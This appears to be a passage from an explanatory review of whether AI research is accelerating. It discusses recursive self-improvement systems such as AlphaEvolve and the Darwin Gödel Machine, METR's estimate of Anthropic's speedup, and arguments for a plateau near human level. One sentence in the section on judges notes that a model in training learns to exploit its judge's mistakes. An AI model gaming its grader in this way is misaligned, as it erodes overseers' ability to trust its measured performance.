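Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds of improvement can get arbitrarily short. He describes four phases of progress. At first, people do all the research and progress is exponential. AI then shortens the rounds, so the growth rate rises. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again, but faster than at first, if each round still multiplies ability by the same factor. Finally, ability flattens as it approaches a ceiling.

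The example below starts like the one at the beginning of this section, with doublings that take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, but it adds two invented limits. No round can take less than two months, and ability can't exceed a million times its starting level.

| Phase | Months | Length of a round | Growth per year | Ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human research | 0 to 24 | 24 months | 1.4-fold | 2 |
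| AI shortens the rounds | 24 to 45 | 12, 6, then 3 months | Rises from 2-fold to 16-fold | 16 |
| Rounds at their minimum | 45 to 71 | 2 months | About 64-fold | About 120,000 |
| Approach to the ceiling | 71 to 81 | 2 months | Falls toward zero growth | About 985,000 |

If rounds of improvement had no minimum length, ability would become infinite after 48 months. With a two-month minimum, it is only 32 times its starting level by then. Most of the improvement comes later, when the growth rate is no longer rising.

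The minimum length of a round limits how fast ability can grow. If each round doubled ability and none could take less than six months, ability would grow at most 4-fold a year. That is not much faster than recent growth in algorithmic efficiency, which several studies estimate at roughly 3-fold a year. Even with the same gain per round, an intelligence explosion could therefore be dramatic or barely noticeable, depending on how far companies can shorten a round.

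### How long real rounds take

The feedback loops in AI research have very different lengths. Ord estimates that developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the current technology for printing circuits on chips, takes decades. Designing a better way to train a model takes months. Redesigning a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can take seconds. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly because each changes only a small part of what makes AI good at research.

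Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a fast loop in which the company's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The system sped up one kernel, a small program for a core calculation in training Gemini, by 23%. It also reduced the time needed to optimize a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

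The loop is a real case of recursive self-improvement, since AlphaEvolve helped to train the models it runs on. But Gemini's training time fell by only 1%, which implies that the kernel accounted for about 5% of it. Even a kernel that took no time would have saved only that 5%. Halving the training time would take 69 successive gains of 1%. A later Google Cloud announcement repeats the 1% figure. This is weak evidence that the gains levelled off, because the company may have made further gains without publishing them.

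AlphaEvolve's search can also be much faster than the work around it. Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems and set up most of the experiments in a few hours each. But in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding the goals and constraints that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A faster search shortens only part of the round if people have to work out what to ask for.

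A second system, described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), is an agent that improves its own code. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the new version will be better. Such proofs are practically impossible for an AI agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* replaces them with tests.

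Their system starts with one programming agent that has two simple tools. In each round, it selects an agent from an archive of earlier versions. That agent studies records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Low-scoring versions stay because they sometimes lead to better ones.

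After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, another benchmark. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks with two rounds running at a time, so each round took roughly eight hours.

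Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so the agent doing the work never improved. That version's scores rose at first but soon levelled off. This is decent evidence that self-improvement helped beyond what a long search would have found anyway, but it doesn't show that rounds get shorter. A better agent can take longer to evaluate, because the system tests promising agents on up to 200 tasks instead of 60.

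The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rewrite their own code but never changed the model itself. Zhang and colleagues call this an inherent limit and leave open whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run. The improved code helped some models much more than others, raising the score from 19% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only from 23% to 33% with OpenAI's o3-mini.

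Later systems let agents change more of the improvement loop. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not fully do. Live-SWE-Agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rewrites its own tools while working on a task. Karpathy's research agent changed how a small model is trained, rather than an agent's scaffolding. It tried a change every four minutes on average, but in total it cut training time by only 11%.

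These cases support Ord's expectation that a fast loop can produce a large gain but needs slower loops to keep going. An agent might double its score in two weeks by rewriting its tools, then improve little until a better model arrives months later. Over several years, its progress would depend mostly on how often better models arrived and how much better each was than the last.

Companies could shorten the slower loop by using efficiency gains to train models faster. If training takes four months and efficiency doubles, the next model could be trained in two. But it would be about as capable as the last one, and to get a more capable model, the company would have to use some of the gain for a larger training run. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum even if AI keeps finding ways to reduce it.

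### Why the measure matters

Whether progress is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it, as with chess ratings. Suppose five models, released a year apart, have the scores in the first row below. The second row shows how many times you have to double 1 to get each score, which is its logarithm in base 2, and the third row is the logarithm of the second.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
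|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Logarithm of that | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Progress across the same models can look super-exponential, exponential or linear, depending on the measure. An Elo rating is a logarithmic measure of the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so if it grew exponentially, those odds would grow super-exponentially. Similarly, a steady doubling of METR's time horizons is exponential growth in hours but linear growth on a logarithmic scale.

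If a score passes every limit by some date (a singularity), so does its logarithm. Researchers can therefore look for a singularity in either Elo ratings or the odds behind them, but when looking for super-exponential growth they have to say which measure they are using.

Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of making a mistake in each hour of work, and this falls by two percentage points a year. The average time between mistakes rises from 10 hours to 12.5, 17, 25 and 50, and becomes infinite after five years. Over the same period, the system's chance of working for an hour without a mistake only rises from 90% to 100%.

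Ord argues that METR's time horizon is somewhat like the time between mistakes. An infinite horizon would mean that AI could do the kinds of computer tasks in the test perfectly, however long they were. It could still be worse than people at learning from few examples or at being creative, and another system could solve harder problems with less computation. METR's longest tasks take people about 16 hours, so the test can't measure longer horizons.

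### What a short record can show

No finite record can show that growth will become singular, because both of Ord's conditions depend on all later rounds. Suppose the first four rounds take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months. Those times are consistent with at least three outcomes. If each round takes 12 months divided by its number, the next two will take 2.4 and 2 months, and there will never be a singularity. If each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many will finish within another three months. If no round can take less than three months, growth will become exponential.

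A long record doesn't solve the problem either. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted two thousand years of world population data with a curve that reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues, who recall this example, noted a month before that date that the population was still finite.

Ord still counts an r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but recommends also studying whether r is changing and how far generation times can fall. Those questions are about causes, so answering them can rule out some futures that fit the past data. For example, engineers might know that a training run can't take less than a month.

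It is easier to tell whether progress is accelerating at all. Li and colleagues calculated how soon an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth under nearly ideal conditions. In their model, improvements are all the same size and arrive at random times. They keep arriving at the same average rate if growth is steady, but if it is accelerating, each one shortens the average wait for the next. The observer sees every improvement from the start, knows the initial rate and how strong the acceleration would be, and decides once, with at most a 5% chance of mistaking either kind of growth for the other.

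For illustration, they used estimates by Chan and colleagues, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes about 24% less time than the one before. The table shows how long the observer has to wait on average and how much time then remains before ability becomes infinite in the model.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Time until the decision | Time remaining |
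|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | About 8 days |

An observer gets warning much earlier from many small improvements than from a few large ones. Each small improvement changes the arrival rate only slightly, but the changes add up, so the evidence grows roughly with the cube of the number of improvements. If improvements are a tenth as large, the observer needs only four or five times as many, and they arrive about ten times as often.

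A company that records every change to its training code could therefore detect acceleration well before outsiders who see only a few model releases a year. Karpathy's 20 or so useful changes each saved about half a percent of training time, closer to the first row of the table than to the third. But real changes vary in size, and some stop helping when combined or scaled up. Nobody knows in advance how strong the acceleration would be. Li and colleagues estimate, without a full proof, that an observer who didn't know the initial rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements to detect acceleration.

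Chance also makes the timing hard to predict. If every improvement is a doubling, ability becomes infinite after 19 months on average, but there is a 5% chance that this takes less than 9.7 months and a 5% chance that it takes more than 31.9. The uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining. A response that takes a year to prepare has at least a 95% chance of being ready in time only if it starts while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In the example, the first doubling is expected to take 4.5 months, so even a response begun at the start would have less than a 95% chance.

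These dates assume that each improvement helps with research immediately. If there is a fixed delay, which Li and colleagues consider elsewhere in the same paper, ability never becomes infinite, and the dates would have to estimate when AI reaches some finite level instead. That requires knowing how long real rounds take. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for reinforcement learning.

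## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year or two earlier, mostly because of help from AI. A month before, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speedup in its own AI research. Both findings are about the pace of progress, while most other published figures cover things that are easier to measure, such as how much code engineers produce or how productive they feel. Those figures can rise a great deal without progress getting faster.

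### Code counts and self-reports

The best-known figure in *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, Anthropic, 2026) is that the company's typical engineer merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat since 2021. Anthropic dates the first rise to 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and a steeper rise to 2026, when models could work alone for longer.

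Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. AI may use more lines for the same job, and when code takes little effort to produce, engineers ask for programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Code is also only one part of research. If, for example, research output rises with the cube root of the amount of code and other work stays the same, eight times as much code only doubles output. If each line is also half as useful as before, output rises only 1.6-fold.

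Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, thinks the figure still implies a large effect. In every model Kwa tried, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output if each line is as good and as concise as before 2025. Others at METR disagree, and Anthropic's caveat casts doubt on the assumption about quality. Google is a counterexample. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, AI's share of the company's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%, yet DeepMind found no significant speedup.

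Results on a single task can also mislead. Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, while Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But a large gain on one piece of code may do little to speed up the whole process, as with AlphaEvolve, which cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

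Staff surveys cover the whole job, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. Some Anthropic engineers said that Claude had made them four times as productive. Redwood Research interprets this claim, taken literally, to mean that Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI if its employees could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considers it very unlikely that the claim is true in this sense.

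Anthropic had also relied on a staff survey when it argued, in its February 2026 risk report, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the report and judged that the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse, among other problems. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report, such as METR's own tests of the model.

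METR ran a trial that randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI tools slowed the developers down by 20% between February and June 2025. The trial also showed that developers' estimates of their speedup can be quite unreliable.

A follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools and more people. METR estimates that with AI, developers who returned from the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits in 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect in either group.

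These estimates are probably too low. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial probably lost many of the people who benefit most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably measure the working time of people who ran several agents at once. It believes AI was probably speeding up open-source developers by late 2025, but it can't tell by how much. The trials are weak evidence about Anthropic's engineers in late 2026, who use much better models.

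### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) avoids some of these problems by measuring how quickly the models themselves improved. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

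The team didn't try out the unreleased models. But it did learn when each one became available to most employees (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). A model can speed up research well before its public release, or without one, so a record of public releases alone can hide part of an acceleration.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Cunningham and colleagues used to measure the feedback loop. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's version contains more programming and agent tasks and that mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

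Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, and METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, making its recent progress look faster than it was, in which case the lower figure is the better guide. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would favor the higher figure.

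Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thought other factors probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but other possibilities remain, such as more chips for experiments or better training data.

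These estimates apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR had found earlier in 2026 that where progress is easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. Progress is harder to check in much of AI research, and Anthropic's models could have improved twice as fast at benchmarks without improving twice as fast at deciding what to investigate. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as finding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers did report "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

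Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying this information could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose what kinds of evidence were missing, and it acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgment more than would be ideal. Its own team had disagreements, and it said much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

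METR disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. Neither is a strong reason to doubt the main estimate, but the 80% is hard to rely on because the reasons for it are secret.

Anthropic's public estimate was slightly lower. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in this than before, because its most concrete tests no longer captured further gains. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR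 calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

Measurements of this kind can't distinguish 1.97 from 2, but the difference matters to Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". It is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible reason. Anthropic said in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed their early warning threshold.

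### From twice the progress to ten times the speed

Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. She argues in three steps that a doubling of progress implies a much larger speedup of the researchers.

1. **Algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast.** Progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms, and training compute is still growing at about its old rate. If each used to contribute half of the growth, measured in logarithms, algorithms now have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.
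2. **Researchers have to speed up even more.** They also need chips for experiments, and AI hasn't multiplied those. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so research output rises with the square root of labour. To double it, researchers must work four times as fast, and to triple it, nine times.
3. **The speedup has to keep growing.** Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help just to maintain the new pace. Because the acceleration has already lasted for months, Cotra raises the estimate to about 10.

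The last step is easy to underestimate, because sustaining a faster pace of progress can take a larger and larger speedup of researchers. Suppose that r is 1 and that algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year. At first, speeding up researchers fourfold is enough to double the pace of algorithmic progress. After six months at that pace, algorithms are 1.7 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, and maintaining the doubled pace takes a 12-fold speedup. After a year, it takes a 36-fold speedup.

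Cotra defines a tenfold speedup as giving every researcher ten days to think, read and write for each day that passes in the outside world. This would help more than having ten times as many researchers, who would duplicate some of each other's work. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12-fold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But such reports are unreliable, so the agreement adds little evidence.

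The result depends heavily on METR's estimate. If progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, the first two steps require a speedup of 2 to 2.6 times. If it is three times as fast, they require a speedup of 16 to 25 times. The assumption about chips matters just as much. The table shows how much faster researchers have to work for algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. σ again measures how well researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

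| σ | Labour is half of research spending | Labour is a third |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.5 times | 7 times |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 6 times | 16 times |
| 0.61 | 30 times | Impossible |
| 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible |

"Impossible" means that even unlimited labour couldn't produce the speedup with the same chips. If METR is right about both the pace and the cause, its finding is some evidence against the lowest values of σ, and against the view that a shortage of chips makes extra AI labour nearly useless. The evidence isn't decisive, because AI may also have reduced the compute each experiment needs, which the table leaves out.

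### Whether the acceleration will continue

Cotra expects the gains to compound by default, and writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a somewhat slower forecast by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

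However, a one-off gain could also produce a temporary acceleration. If new tools made researchers four times as fast and then never improved, algorithms would at first improve twice as fast as normal, under the same assumptions as before. A year later the pace would have fallen to 1.2 times normal, and it would keep falling toward the old rate. In the long run, algorithms would be about seven and a half months ahead of where they would otherwise have been.

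Progress could also remain twice as fast without accelerating further. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration is self-sustaining only if the strength of the feedback loop is above 1. A weaker loop still amplifies the growth that comes from hiring people and buying chips. With a strength of 0.5, each percentage point of growth from those sources leads to another half point through better AI, which leads to another quarter point, and so on. The total is two points, so the growth rate doubles and then stays at that level.

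| Strength of the loop | Eventual pace of algorithmic progress, compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.67 | 3 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps accelerating |

If algorithms now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, as Cotra infers, a loop strength of 0.6 to 0.67 would be enough to explain it. That is close to the 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues calculated from Anthropic's staff survey. The comparison is rough, since progress takes time to settle at a new pace and the loop probably gets stronger as AI takes over more of the research. Still, a doubling can happen without the above-threshold loop that Cotra's extrapolation requires.

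Scores from Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the simplest version of a one-off gain, in which scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. Mowshowitz acknowledges that one could argue for that pattern from the public models alone. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimated speedup to 1.9-fold, from about 1.7-fold in a document Anthropic had published earlier.

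A mixture of the two still fits. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate matched the data quite well. On that reading, part of the apparent doubling came from one unusually large model and won't recur every year. Two of the internal models also appear to be closely related to public ones, scoring within two points of them, so they provide less independent evidence than they seem to.

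A new training method can speed up AI progress even if AI is not speeding up the research. For example, Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on several measures of AI ability that seemed to coincide with the first reasoning models in 2024, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. METR's data cover only one year of faster progress, which is too short to show whether the growth rate is still rising.

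### Google DeepMind's opposite finding

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though it also found that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that the new model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

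The steady index is stronger evidence than the 88%. A person might spend five minutes steering a change that would once have taken a day, so work can get much faster even while nearly all of it still involves people. The 88% does show that Google DeepMind was far from running its research without people.

Six weeks later, the company's chief sounded more optimistic. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Kavukcuoglu and the October report could both be right. AI could be doing a large share of the work while progress continues at its usual pace, if the remaining improvements are getting harder to find, or the lab's progress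 may have sped up since the report. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, so the October report remains the better evidence about Google.

Anthropic may be ahead of Google in automating research. The two companies also use different indexes and baselines. And a 1.3-fold speedup, at the low end of METR's range, would be easy to miss in noisy data.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Naam compared the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length predicted from the same models' benchmark scores. The predicted length was 33 times the actual length at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. The length of real tasks at OpenAI also grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasters' extrapolations implied.

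If Anthropic's models have a similar gap, they could be getting better at benchmarks twice as fast while their usefulness in research grows more slowly. However, Naam had almost no data from Anthropic and considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the others. Real tasks can also be impossible or badly described, which would make AI look less capable than it is. The comparison is a good reason to doubt forecasts that convert benchmark scores directly into months of autonomous research, but AI could still be speeding up research, because an assistant that reliably completes ten-minute tasks can save a researcher a lot of time.

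### Public discoveries

If AI were speeding up research in general, discoveries should be arriving more often. METR's August 2026 study counted discoveries in algorithm optimization and other fields, whether or not anyone had credited AI. It found no clear acceleration in algorithm optimization.

The number of security flaws found rose most sharply. Developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. Firefox's count rose from 210 in 2025 to 342 by early August 2026. But as with lines of code, the number of discoveries can rise much faster than their importance. In the first half of 2026, the number of known flaws was 45% higher than in the previous six months, while the number that attackers exploited was 10% higher.

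In mathematics, the number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server roughly doubled, from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. METR also checked several established lists of unsolved problems and found three problems that AI had helped to solve in 2026, which it considered weak evidence of acceleration.

The steady pace in algorithms is harder to explain, because algorithms are the field closest to AI research. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013. Its developers have credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. In a contest to train an image classifier in the shortest time, an AI system cut the record by about 23%, but people had made gains of that size before. METR calls the steady pace something of a puzzle, because one research team had used a simple AI method to improve on the best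 known solutions to all five optimization problems it tried.

AI may have contributed more than these records show. Contestants in the nanoGPT contest made little progress between January and August 2025 but have progressed regularly since, and METR thinks some may conceivably have used AI without saying so. Anthropic also limits the help its public model, Claude Fable 5, gives with frontier AI development, so people outside the company can't fully use it for the kind of research in which METR found an acceleration.

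## Would progress stop near the top of the human range?

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but the pace of progress doesn't determine how far it will go. AI could reach the level of the best human experts quickly and then stall there for years. An argument for a plateau at that level has to explain why progress would stop there rather than well below or far above it. Some obstacles are directly connected to people. For example, AI might run out of human-made training material that is better than its own work. Other obstacles, such as the rising difficulty of research, could slow progress at any level of ability.

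### Learning from human work

A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, argues that human writing is "unlikely to carry us past the level of human ability" because it contains few examples of work better than that of elite experts. The essay predicted that progress would flatten well short of superhuman AI until developers added abilities such as memory and iterative exploration. It also quotes two writers who kept finding questions that some expert could answer but no book or website did. A master chef, for example, may not be able to explain their own skill. In such fields, a model that learned only from text could stop improving before it matches the best people.

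But a model that imitates many people can do better than any of them. Suppose five doctors each get 80% of yes-or-no diagnoses right and make their mistakes independently. A model trained on their diagnoses that learned to give the majority's answer would be right 94% of the time. A model can also combine knowledge that no single person has, such as organic chemistry and patent law. If all five doctors had learned the same mistaken theory, though, the model would learn it too.

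Trial and error can correct mistakes that everyone shares. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of Go in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). DeepMind's AlphaGo started from a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started from no games, played against itself for three days and became far better than any person. Yudkowsky adds that human civilization also taught itself, since "we didn't learn from aliens". Human knowledge must therefore have first come from something other than imitation.

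Developers train today's models first on human writing and then with reinforcement learning, so the models learn both by imitation and by trial and error. The limits of human writing are therefore a good reason to expect a plateau only in areas where trial and error doesn't work.

### Fields without checkable answers

AlphaGo Zero could learn from millions of games because the rules of Go determine who won. No program can determine whether a company chose the right strategy or a historian found the real cause of a war. Ord thinks AI's performance may plateau in fields like these. If it does, even unlimited computation might not make AI more capable than people in every field.

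A related worry is that AI agents lack variety. Agents on a research project are often copies of one model, and Salvaggio argues that they therefore converge on the same kinds of task and idea. This could explain why agents in the experiment with unpublished machine-learning papers kept following approaches that had failed. Salvaggio thinks it may be possible to automate variety, but that doing so is very different from setting many agents to work on tasks that a program can grade.

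Salvaggio contrasts this view with a November 2026 prediction by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within "a couple of months", and thought this would lead to AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. The second step depends on AI researchers finding a way to train models in fields where answers are hard to check.

One way is to use judges, because recognizing good work is often easier than producing it. Many people who could never write a great novel can tell a good one from a bad one. If judges can reliably pick the better of two answers, training can keep improving a model until they can no longer tell which is better. By then the model would do better work than the judges could, but perhaps not much better than the best judges could recognize. This limit is one of the few specific reasons why progress might level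 off near the top of the human range.

AI judges might raise that limit, since each generation of models could help grade the next. But a model in training also learns to exploit its judge's mistakes. If an AI judge gives higher scores to confident answers, the model's answers will become more confident whether or not they become more accurate.

Many fields also have real but slow checks. A business plan succeeds or fails over several years, and a medical trial eventually shows whether a drug works. Ten five-year checks done one after another take fifty years, though running trials in parallel or using past records could shorten this. AI could improve very slowly in such a field without having reached a permanent limit, although the difference might not matter much to people living through those decades.

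### Whether problems get harder faster than minds get better

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves argued that a "complexity brake" would hold back human-level AI. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their main example, that understanding the structure of the brain "is getting harder as we learn more". According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, the argument is that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that getting the software requires a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. Allen thought this scientific understanding was unlikely by 2045.

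AI developers mostly took the third route. They trained large neural networks without first working out how the brain does the same things, so the difficulty of neuroscience slowed them much less than Allen expected. The complexity brake could still apply to AI research.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes that case in more detail. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. For every billion dollars of research spending, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that this difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so replacing people with AI won't remove it.

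Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. A survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling found that exponentially more computation brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

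Whether the gains are linear depends partly on the scale used to measure them, as with Elo ratings in chess. Thorstad invited defenders of an intelligence explosion to name a performance measure that rises exponentially, and METR's time horizon is now a reasonable candidate. Even linear progress doesn't stop at the human level. Chess programs gained rating points at a roughly steady pace and kept improving past the best human players.

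Thorstad is also arguing mainly about AI far above the top of the human range. He disputes that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, perhaps exceeding them by as much as people exceed mice. He concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Someone could accept all of his arguments and still expect AI to become clearly better than the best human experts.

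A simple calculation shows what rising difficulty would have to look like to cause a plateau near human level. Suppose that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. In the same amount of time, a designer four times as intelligent could then design a mind only twice as intelligent. If c is the level of the first AI that a human team can design, and the team's own level is 1, each generation follows from the last:

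next level = c × √(current level)

If the first AI is twice as intelligent as the team, its successors reach 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67 times the team's level, and the series levels off at 4 times. In general, if the first AI is c times as intelligent as the team, the series levels off at c² times the team's level. The plateau is 100 times the human level if c = 10, and 1.21 times if c = 1.1. Steeply rising difficulty therefore stops AI near the human level only if people can barely design anything more intelligent than themselves. Spending more time on each generation would raise the plateau.

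*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* suggests why c might be so close to 1. A more intelligent mind has to keep track of more facts and subtler connections between them, and beyond some point this burden might grow too quickly. The essay compares this to rocketry, where leaving Earth is hard but would be nearly impossible if the planet were even moderately larger. It calls this kind of limit "conceivable" but offers no evidence that it lies just above human ability. Yudkowsky answers all such arguments by asking why the same limit didn't stop people from becoming much more intelligent than chimpanzees.

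### Surroundings and culture

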